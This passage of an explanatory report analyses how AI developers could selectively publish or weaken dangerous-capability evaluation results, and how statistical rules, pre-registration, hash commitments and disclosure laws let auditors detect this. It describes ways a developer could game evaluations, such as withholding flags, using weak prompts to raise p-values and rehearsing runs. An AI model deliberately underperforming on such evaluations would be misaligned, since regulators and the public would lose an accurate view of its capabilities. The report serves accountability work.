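Closed testing gives a minimum number of true flags for any list of flags. Applied to the nine withheld flags, it shows with 90% confidence that at least four are true. A reader who sees only the published cyber flag cannot calculate this number, but an auditor with all 20 p-values could publish it without naming the evaluations.

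### Reasons to withhold a flag

Scientists usually gain from publishing a discovery, but a developer that publishes a dangerous-capability flag may face a delayed release, expensive safeguards or bad publicity. If it wants to publish as few flags as it can, it will probably publish only those that nobody would believe it had missed. In the earlier battery, those are the ten obvious flags, and the FDR of the published set is zero. The published set can therefore have a low FDR even if the developer has concealed everything that readers did not already know.

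The incentive can also differ between domains. A developer that sells security software may be happy to advertise a cyber flag but not a biology flag. Inflated FDR is then the greater concern in cyber, while omitted flags are the greater concern in biology.

Developers also have good reasons to withhold results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the risks of giving outside evaluators more information about a model. Leaked details of harmful capabilities, or of ways around the safeguards, could help attackers, and competitors could copy trade secrets. A flag may also be redundant, or the developer may doubt the measurement behind it.

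Few of these reasons justify hiding that a flag exists. Usually the prompts and transcripts are the hazardous part, so a developer can often report a chemistry flag without publishing them. An exception is when attackers could learn from the flag alone which model to use. For redundant flags, developers need only report how many there are.

Doubts about a measurement are harder to assess, because people tend to look for faults in results they dislike. Suppose a review finds a plausible fault in 30% of sound evaluations. A developer that reviews only its ten flags will discard three of them on average, even if all ten are true. It will also overlook any faults that caused the ten unflagged evaluations to miss a capability. Reviewing all 20 evaluations by the same standard before the run avoids both problems.

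### If the developer has to show that the model is safe

A regulator could reverse the null hypothesis, so that the model's success rate is assumed to be at or above the threshold t until the evidence shows otherwise. Rejecting this null is a safety claim, and its p-value is the lower tail of the binomial distribution:

$$p=\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{n}{i}\,t^{i}(1-t)^{n-i}$$

GPT-6 Astra scored 41.36% on ProtocolQA, which has 108 questions and a threshold of 54%. This gives a p-value of about 0.007, which is fairly strong evidence that the model's success rate on such questions is below the threshold.

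Many scores support neither a flag nor a safety claim. With 156 questions, a threshold of 36.4% and a 5% significance level, a flag requires at least 68 correct answers and a safety claim requires at most 46. With 30 questions, a safety claim requires at most six. A developer that runs a short evaluation is likely to avoid a flag under the original null, but it is also likely to be unable to make a safety claim under the reversed null.

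BH now limits the expected share of false safety claims, and the developer, like a scientist, wants to publish its rejections. The earlier failures of selective publication therefore return, and they are more worrying here. If the model plainly lacks ten capabilities and is exactly at the threshold for the other ten, leaving out the obvious safety claims raises the FDR of the published ones to 43%, just as it did with obvious flags. To pad the evaluations in this case, a developer would add tasks that no current model can do.

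The 43% is a worst case because it assumes that the model's true success rate is exactly at the threshold on ten evaluations. If each evaluation had 156 questions and a threshold of 36.4%, and the model's true success rate on those ten were 44%, the figure would be below 1%. False safety claims mostly concern capabilities close to the threshold.

A regulator may only care about the combined claim that the model is below all 20 thresholds. The developer can then test each evaluation at the 5% level and make the combined claim only if all 20 tests reject. The developer doesn't need to correct for multiple testing, because if the combined claim is false, at least one null is true, and the test of that null has at most a 5% chance of rejecting it. If the regulator fixed the list beforehand, omitting an unfavourable result doesn't help, because the claim requires all 20 tests to reject. The drawback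 is low power. If the model is safe and each independent test has a 90% chance of showing it, all 20 reject only 12% of the time.

Non-inferiority trials in medicine use a similar test. The null hypothesis is that a new treatment is worse than the established one by at least a stated margin, and rejecting it supports the claim that the new treatment is not unacceptably worse. A well-known weakness of these trials is that carelessness, such as patients skipping doses, can make the two treatments look alike, which helps the sponsor. In an ordinary trial, the same carelessness tends to hide a real benefit, which hurts the sponsor. Weak prompts, refusals and broken tools similarly help a safety claim by lowering the model's score. So even with the null reversed, which removes the reward for short evaluations, a developer can still benefit from running a poor one.

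### What readers can infer from silence

Readers could respond to missing results by assuming the worst. Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, 1981) and Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*, 1981) independently showed that this assumption can lead to full disclosure, a result known as unravelling.

*Module 4*, a set of lecture slides by Jiang (2025), illustrates Grossman's argument with a manager who is selling a firm. The firm's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and only the manager knows it. If buyers paid the average of 1/2 when a manager disclosed nothing, every manager with a better firm would disclose. Buyers would then expect the remaining firms to be worth 1/4 on average, so managers with firms worth more than 1/4 would disclose too. The price for the firms still undisclosed would fall to 1/8 and eventually to zero,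 so every manager discloses.

In Milgrom's model, a salesman has N pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, and the salesman's best response is to reveal everything relevant. Similarly, readers who know that a battery has five chemistry evaluations but see only four results would assume that the fifth raised a flag. A developer whose fifth evaluation raised no flag would therefore publish its result.

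The argument holds only if disclosure is truthful and costs nothing, and readers know what information the developer has. Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Readers of a system card usually can't, because they don't know which evaluations the developer ran. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) analyses this case for firms, where investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. Managers in this case disclose only part of what they know.

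Jiang's example can show how much stays hidden. Suppose there is a probability u that the manager never learned the firm's value. An informed manager then stays silent whenever the value is below

$$v^*=\frac{\sqrt{u}}{1+\sqrt{u}}$$

If u is 25%, the worst third of values stay hidden. Even if u is 1%, the worst 9% do. By analogy, a small doubt about whether a developer ran an evaluation can let the developer hide its most alarming results.

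A cost of disclosure has a similar effect. If disclosing costs 0.1, a manager discloses only when the value is at least 0.1 above the price investors would pay if the manager stayed silent, so the worst fifth of values stay hidden. For a developer, the equivalent could be the risk of helping an attacker, which is likely to be highest for the most dangerous results.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the N pieces of data. The salesman then reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A developer writing a short summary of a long battery has the same incentive to select favourable results, even if readers know how many evaluations there were.

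Organizations sometimes withhold good results too, so a reader who always assumes the worst can misjudge them. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018), from Columbia Law School, describes a study by Luca and Smith in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. In a study by Bederson and colleagues, the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings.

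### Committing to a test before the results

*Optimal Pre-analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2024) starts from the case where unravelling fails. An analyst sees some results and chooses which to report to a decision-maker. The analyst can hide results but not falsify them, and wants the same decision whatever the results, such as approval of a drug. The decision-maker doesn't know which results exist, so the analyst can plausibly deny having any that are missing.

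In one example, an analyst has up to ten independent results, each available with a probability between 50% and 90%, and reports whichever subset looks best. A naive decision-maker treats the reported results as the full set and tests at the 5% level. This test wrongly rejects a true null nearly 50% of the time. A decision-maker who rejects only when all ten results are present avoids this error but has less than a 5% chance of detecting a real effect.

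The best solution is a pre-analysis plan. Before seeing the data, the analyst chooses a valid test of all the results that might be available. The decision-maker then applies that test and assumes the worst about any missing result. In the example, the analyst lists the results that will be available, and the test cannot reject if any of them is missing. This plan keeps the error rate at exactly 5% and detects real effects much more often than the best test without a plan.

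The model fits a developer that wants a regulator to accept a safety claim. The developer would register its evaluations and its test, and the regulator would treat any missing result as if the AI model had exceeded that evaluation's threshold.

Kasy and Spiess's testing result concerns a single decision and doesn't carry over directly to BH. Suppose the regulator sets every missing p-value to 1 and runs BH at 10%. The surviving claims form a self-consistent list, but the developer can still influence its length by choosing what to omit. Su's theorem limits the FDR to about 33%, not 10%, if the true nulls are positively dependent. With Holm's procedure the limit stays at 10%, because raising a p-value to 1 cannot add a rejection.

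Plans also take effort to write. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) argues that researchers cannot feasibly anticipate every contingency and describe the best response to it. It mentions one study whose follow-up papers needed ten additional plans, totalling 368 pages.

### A developer that already suspects the answer

Selection can also happen before any test. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) studies a company that knows whether its drug works and decides whether to pay for a trial. The regulator doesn't know whether the drug works, and has no estimate of how many companies have ineffective drugs.

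Suppose a trial costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company would gain $40 million on average, so it does. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be ineffective, even though the test is the same in both cases.

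Bates and colleagues allow the regulator to cap the company's profit according to the strength of the evidence. Their main theorem says that a scheme gives the best worst-case outcome if and only if no company can expect to profit from an ineffective drug. If f(Z) is the permitted profit given trial data Z, and C is the cost of the trial, this requires

$$\mathrm{E}[f(Z)]\le C\quad\text{for every ineffective drug}$$

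Dividing by C shows that f(Z)/C must be an e-value. If approval is all or nothing and worth R, the chance of approving an ineffective drug must be at most C/R.

For AI developers, this standard could be very strict. If a battery costs $5 million and a release is worth $1 billion, a model that exceeds the thresholds must have at most a 0.5% chance of passing. A developer that also fears liability or damage to its reputation would need less deterrence. BH does not provide this deterrence. A regulator that ran BH on all submissions together would limit the expected share of approvals that are false, but submissions of many unsafe models would make the cutoff stricter for safe ones.

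The assumption that the company knows the answer is strong, since developers run evaluations partly to find out what a model can do. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) relaxes this assumption by giving the company only private beliefs about its product. The regulator offers a menu of tests at different costs, designed so that the company's choice reveals something about those beliefs.

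### Changing the results before BH runs

So far the developer has chosen among genuine results. Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, study an adversary who changes the p-values before BH is applied. The adversary knows which nulls are true and lowers a few of their large p-values enough for BH to flag them. Each planted flag also raises the p-value cutoff, which can lead to more false flags.

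The simulations use 1,000 tests, 900 of them with true nulls, and q = 0.10. The table gives the FDR after the changes, according to how far the real effects shift the test statistics.

| p-values changed | No shift | Shift of 1 standard deviation | Shift of 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 75% | 14% |
| 10 | 99% | 84% | 36% |
| 100 | 99% | 91% | 72% |

A planted flag makes up a larger share of all flags when real effects are weak, because BH then usually flags little or nothing else. In a test on credit card data with 100 frauds among 1,000 transactions, changing ten p-values raised the average share of flags that were false from 9% to 23%.

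These figures don't measure the effect of selective publication. A developer that only chooses which flags to publish can't push the FDR above BH's familywise error rate, but an adversary who changes the p-values can. Holm's procedure makes it safe to withhold flags, but it doesn't protect against altered p-values, because it would also flag a planted p-value of 0.001.

A developer that wants fewer flags would raise p-values instead. In the running example, if poor prompts raise the p-values of the four flagged cyber evaluations to 0.5, BH flags three evaluations instead of ten. Three of the seven lost flags, including the only chemistry flag, belong to evaluations that the developer didn't change.

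An auditor who received the complete flagged set would notice if the developer withheld its cyber flags from the public report, but not if it had weakened the prompts so that those flags never existed. Detecting weakened prompts requires running the model. Charnock and colleagues argue that outside evaluators with deeper access and more time would miss fewer dangerous capabilities, and that lasting access to the same model would prevent developers from cherry-picking runs. At present, they write, evaluators often get days rather than weeks, and many can only send the model queries and read its answers.

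## Registration and disclosure duties

An outsider who cannot run the model can still check the statistics behind a published list of flags. A full check needs five things:

1. the number of evaluations in the battery, m
2. the p-values, preferably all of them but at least those of the published flags
3. the target rate, q
4. the publication rule
5. proof that the developer fixed q and the rule before it saw the results

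### Checking a list with something missing

In the running example, a developer uses Focused BH to publish the strongest flag in each domain and reports three flags: cyber (p = 0.0001), biology (p = 0.001) and autonomy (p = 0.008). A reader who has all five items can repeat the calculation and confirm that the 10% limit on the FDR applies, under the usual assumptions about the p-values. The table shows the effect of removing one item at a time.

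| Missing item | What the reader can still check | What the reader cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| the 17 unpublished p-values | all three flags meet the Focused BH limit of 0.015, and cyber and biology also meet the Bonferroni limit of 0.005 | whether the rule should have produced a fourth flag |
| all the p-values | nothing about any particular flag | whether the developer applied the procedure correctly |
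| m | how large the battery could be before each flag fails | whether any flag meets its limit |
| q | cyber and biology pass Bonferroni at a level the reader sets, such as 10% | whether the developer chose q to suit the results |
| the publication rule | Holm's procedure covers cyber and biology | any 10% limit for the full list of three |
| proof of timing | the same as without the rule | whether the developer chose the rule to suit the results |

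The unpublished p-values matter because a developer could break its own rule by leaving out a domain. If the chemistry p-value had been 0.012 instead of 0.030, Focused BH would have published a chemistry flag too. A developer that dropped that flag would still publish three flags that meet the limit of 0.015. The list would be self-consistent, but the best general bound on its FDR would be Su's 33%.

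Small p-values can make up for some uncertainty about m, the number of tests run. Under a Bonferroni correction at 10%, the cyber flag remains significant with up to 1,000 tests, the biology flag with up to 100 and the autonomy flag with up to 12. A reader who is sure that the developer ran no more than 100 tests can accept the first two flags without knowing the exact number. But a developer reaches 100 tests with only 20 evaluations if it runs each with five prompts.

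The number of evaluations a developer ran is the hardest item to verify. Readers can often recompute a p-value from a score, but nothing in a system card can prove that the developer ran no other evaluations. To check the number, someone outside the company would need a complete record of the evaluations.

### A regulator's complete file

A company that wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a new drug must report to the agency the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including those it never publishes. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files with the medical journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

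| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as if positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 trials published in journals, 94% appeared positive, compared with 51% of the trials in the FDA's files. The drugs' average effect looked 32% larger in the journals than in the files, and the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

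Unpublished trials account for only about half of the gap between the 51% of all trials that the FDA judged positive and the 94% of published trials that the journals presented as positive. If the journals had presented every published trial as the FDA judged it, 37 of the 51, or 73%, would have been positive. The other half of the gap comes from 11 trials that the journals presented more favourably than the FDA did. Similarly, a complete list of an AI developer's evaluations would show readers which results were missing, but they would also need the original thresholds to notice that the developer had reinterpreted a result.

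Because the FDA's files are complete, the comparison directly measures how much the journals left out or changed. It cannot show who was responsible, since companies may not have submitted some trials for publication and journals may have rejected others. It also doesn't measure a false discovery rate, because a trial that the FDA considers positive can still be a false alarm. Since drug companies want positive results, the closest parallel in AI is a developer that publishes only the tests on which its model looks safe.

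Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. In the meantime, new rules had required companies to register trials and report their results. Journals presented all 15 positive trials in line with the FDA's view, along with 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs by the update's count). The published results exaggerated the average effect by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older drugs.

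Registration seems to have helped, based on the update's list of trials. Six of the negative trials never appeared in a journal, and none of the six had a registry number. All eight negative trials with a number were published, though two of them looked positive in the journal version. This is weak evidence, because five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, and trials without a number may be older.

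### Naming the outcome before the trial

Registration can also stop researchers from choosing their primary outcome after they see the data. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen (57%) of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards.

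Researchers registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. Registration required them to name their primary outcome in advance. In 12 of the 25 later trials, they found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Kaplan and Irvin point out that almost half of the later trials might therefore have reported a success if the researchers had been free to choose the outcome afterwards. Unpublished trials probably don't explain the decline, because an earlier analysis found that researchers had published 97% of the institute's trials of this size.

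The decline is striking, but the study cannot show that registration caused it. Registration and publication date coincide perfectly in this sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have caused the decline. Kaplan and Irvin found that placebo use had barely changed (60% of trials before and 64% after), but they could not rule out better routine care, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to detect. The institute had also become more involved in designing the trials.

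Fewer of the later trials in Kaplan and Irvin's tables also measured an intermediate result, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery (4 of 25, compared with 16 of the 30 earlier trials). This does not seem to explain the decline, because among trials that measured events such as deaths, strokes and heart attacks, the share that found a benefit fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

Even if registration did cause the decline, some of the 17 earlier successes may reflect treatments that work, and the study provides no independent way to tell which. An AI developer has comparable freedom if it can choose among prompts, scoring methods or model versions after a run.

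### Proposals for AI reports

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemistry and biology benchmarks by McCaslin and colleagues, would give readers much of what they need to compute p-values. For full credit, a report must give the number of questions, an uncertainty measure, the number of runs, and the range of scores that would count for or against a dangerous capability. It must also state whether the developer set that range before or after the run.

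One sample passage gives a mean score of 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. If the threshold were 42%, a reader could calculate a p-value of about 0.023 from the interval. But if all ten runs used the same questions and the interval reflects only the differences between runs, this p-value does not account for chance in which questions were on the test.

STREAM also covers falsification by requiring a report to state which results would have changed its conclusion about risk. For full credit, the report must also say whether the developer registered this interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. In the sample text, a developer tells the British and American government institutes beforehand which five conditions it will check, and that meeting three of them would put the model in a higher risk tier. A developer that discloses that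 it registered nothing seems to earn full credit too, because STREAM grades the reporting, not the evaluation itself.

STREAM applies only to evaluations that appear in the report, so a developer loses no points for leaving one out entirely. This is the main gap when checking a published subset. The standard lets developers withhold hazardous details if they give them to a third party that vouches for them in the report, and the same arrangement could cover the total number of evaluations.

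Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, come closer to the full list of five items. Their checklist, which draws on a review of 52 papers, includes these questions:

- How did the evaluators handle multiple comparisons, and which analyses did they specify in advance?
- Did they register a plan for what they would report?
- Did they test earlier versions of the model without reporting the results?
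- How do they address the risk of selective reporting and unreported evaluations?
- Have they published hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, of any registrations that they cannot make public?

If a developer answered every question, readers would know its publication rule and have proof of when it set the rule. They might still not know m, because the developer can explain how it handles unreported evaluations without saying how many there are.

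Reuel and colleagues also built a public platform that collects results on 635 benchmarks. It has a field for a link to a registered plan, but that field is empty for every benchmark. Some plans may have been registered without being linked there. Independent checks are also rare, since only one party has reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the platform's 5% threshold.

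Confidential access could give outside evaluators the numbers that a public report leaves out. Charnock and colleagues include a developer's internal evaluation results among the information that could be shared this way. An evaluator with all of those results could count the evaluations, compute every p-value and run BH independently. To protect secrets, Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements, on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts and records of who opened which files.

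Some of these safeguards could hinder checks for selective publication. One limits evaluators to the information they need for their role, but an evaluator must see the whole battery to confirm the number of evaluations, m. A confidentiality agreement could also prevent the evaluator from revealing that the developer withheld a flag. The developer and evaluator would therefore have to agree before the run on what the evaluator may publish, such as the number of evaluations, the number of flags and whether the public list follows the declared rule.

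| Item | STREAM | Evaluation Cards checklist | Evaluator with all internal results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of evaluations | no | an explanation, not a count | yes |
| p-values of published flags | usually enough to compute them | usually enough to compute them | yes |
| Unpublished p-values | no | no | yes |
| Target q | no | if the developer explains its correction | if the developer set one |
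| Publication rule | no | yes, in the reporting plan | if the developer wrote one |
| Proof of timing | for how results affect the risk conclusion | yes, through registration or a hash | if the evaluator received the rule before the run |

### Proving that the rule came first

A developer may not want to publish its plan before the run, because the plan could describe hazardous tests. It can instead publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the plan without revealing it. The usual tool is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. The developer would proceed as follows:

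1. Write a plan that lists the evaluations, their thresholds, q and the publication rule.
2. Generate a long random string r, and compute the hash of r and the plan together.
3. Post the hash in a public registry that records the time, and then run the evaluations.
4. Release r and the plan with the results, so that anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the registered one.

If the developer has changed even one character of the plan, the hashes will not match. The random string keeps outsiders from guessing the plan's contents. Without it, an attacker who knew everything in a plan except which of 200 pathogens a test concerned could hash all 200 possible plans and see which one matched.

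The developer can also commit to each part of the plan separately. If it published one hash for each of 20 evaluations and another for the publication rule, readers would know from the start that the battery has 20 evaluations. After the run, the developer could reveal the rule and the harmless evaluations to everyone, and the hazardous ones only to an auditor. Readers would still know how many evaluations remained secret, which unravelling requires.

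The developer can still run a 21st evaluation without registering it. Readers can protect themselves against false flags by ignoring any flag from an unregistered evaluation, but they have no similar protection if the developer gets an alarming result from one and doesn't publish it.

A developer could also register several plans with different publication rules and reveal only the most convenient one. The registry therefore has to show how many plans the developer has registered for each model. If the developer registered two, readers should halve the target for each, as they would for any choice between two declared filters.

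A registered hash proves that the plan existed by a certain time, but not that the results came later. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of anomaly detection methods, registered hashes of its files with OSF, a public research registry, four times between 13 and 16 October 2026. The researchers kept the registrations private until the paper appeared, and readers can now check the released plan against the first registration. The evidence of timing for their later follow-up work comes from private records.

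*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) reports that the researchers saved their decision rules in a version-controlled repository and started one of the main runs 18 seconds later. The run's log contains the identifier of that version of the rules, so a genuine log cannot be older than the rules. To fake the order, the researchers would have had to fabricate hours of model output.

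Neither method prevents a rehearsal. A developer could run the battery in private, write a publication rule that suits the results, register it and run the same questions again. One solution is for an outsider to draw fresh questions from a larger bank after the developer has registered its plan. The guarantee then holds even after a rehearsal, because the random errors in the official run are independent of those in the rehearsal.

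### What the law requires

Current laws give regulators more information than they give the public, and they do not require developers to publish every evaluation. The laws rely heavily on safety frameworks, the policies in which companies describe how they assess and limit severe risks.

The EU AI Act classes the most capable general-purpose models as posing systemic risk and requires their providers to evaluate them and document the methods and results. The EU's AI Office can request this documentation, but the public cannot. As Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, providers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which requires them to give the AI Office their frameworks. Signatories also send the Office a report on each model, with the results of evaluations relevant to systemic risk. They publish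 a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

California's SB 53 requires more public disclosure. Large developers must publish their frameworks and, under the law as enacted, summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results with each new frontier model. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other reasons. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

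| Law or code | Every evaluation or a summary? | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | documentation of evaluation methods and results | the AI Office, on request |
| EU Code of Practice | results relevant to systemic risk, with a public summary where necessary | the AI Office, and sometimes the public |
| SB 53 | summaries of risk assessments and their results | the public, with summaries on internal use going to California's Office of Emergency Services |
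| RAISE Act | summaries, on the model of SB 53 | the public and the state |

No federal law in the United States imposes a comparable duty, and bills that would do so are still pending in Congress.

None of these rules requires a developer to set a target q or declare a publication rule. The AI Office can best check a public list because it can ask for the results behind it. Readers of a summary under SB 53 could do this check only if the developer chose to include the number of evaluations and the p-values.

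A developer could make a publication rule binding by including it in its safety framework. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. They assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria and gave them a median score of 18%, partly because phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" leave much to the company's discretion. A commitment to run 20 named evaluations, apply Focused BH at 10% and publish the strongest flag in each domain would give the company much less discretion. If the developer then left out a chemistry flag that the rule required, it would violate its framework, but the state would need the unpublished p-values to prove it.
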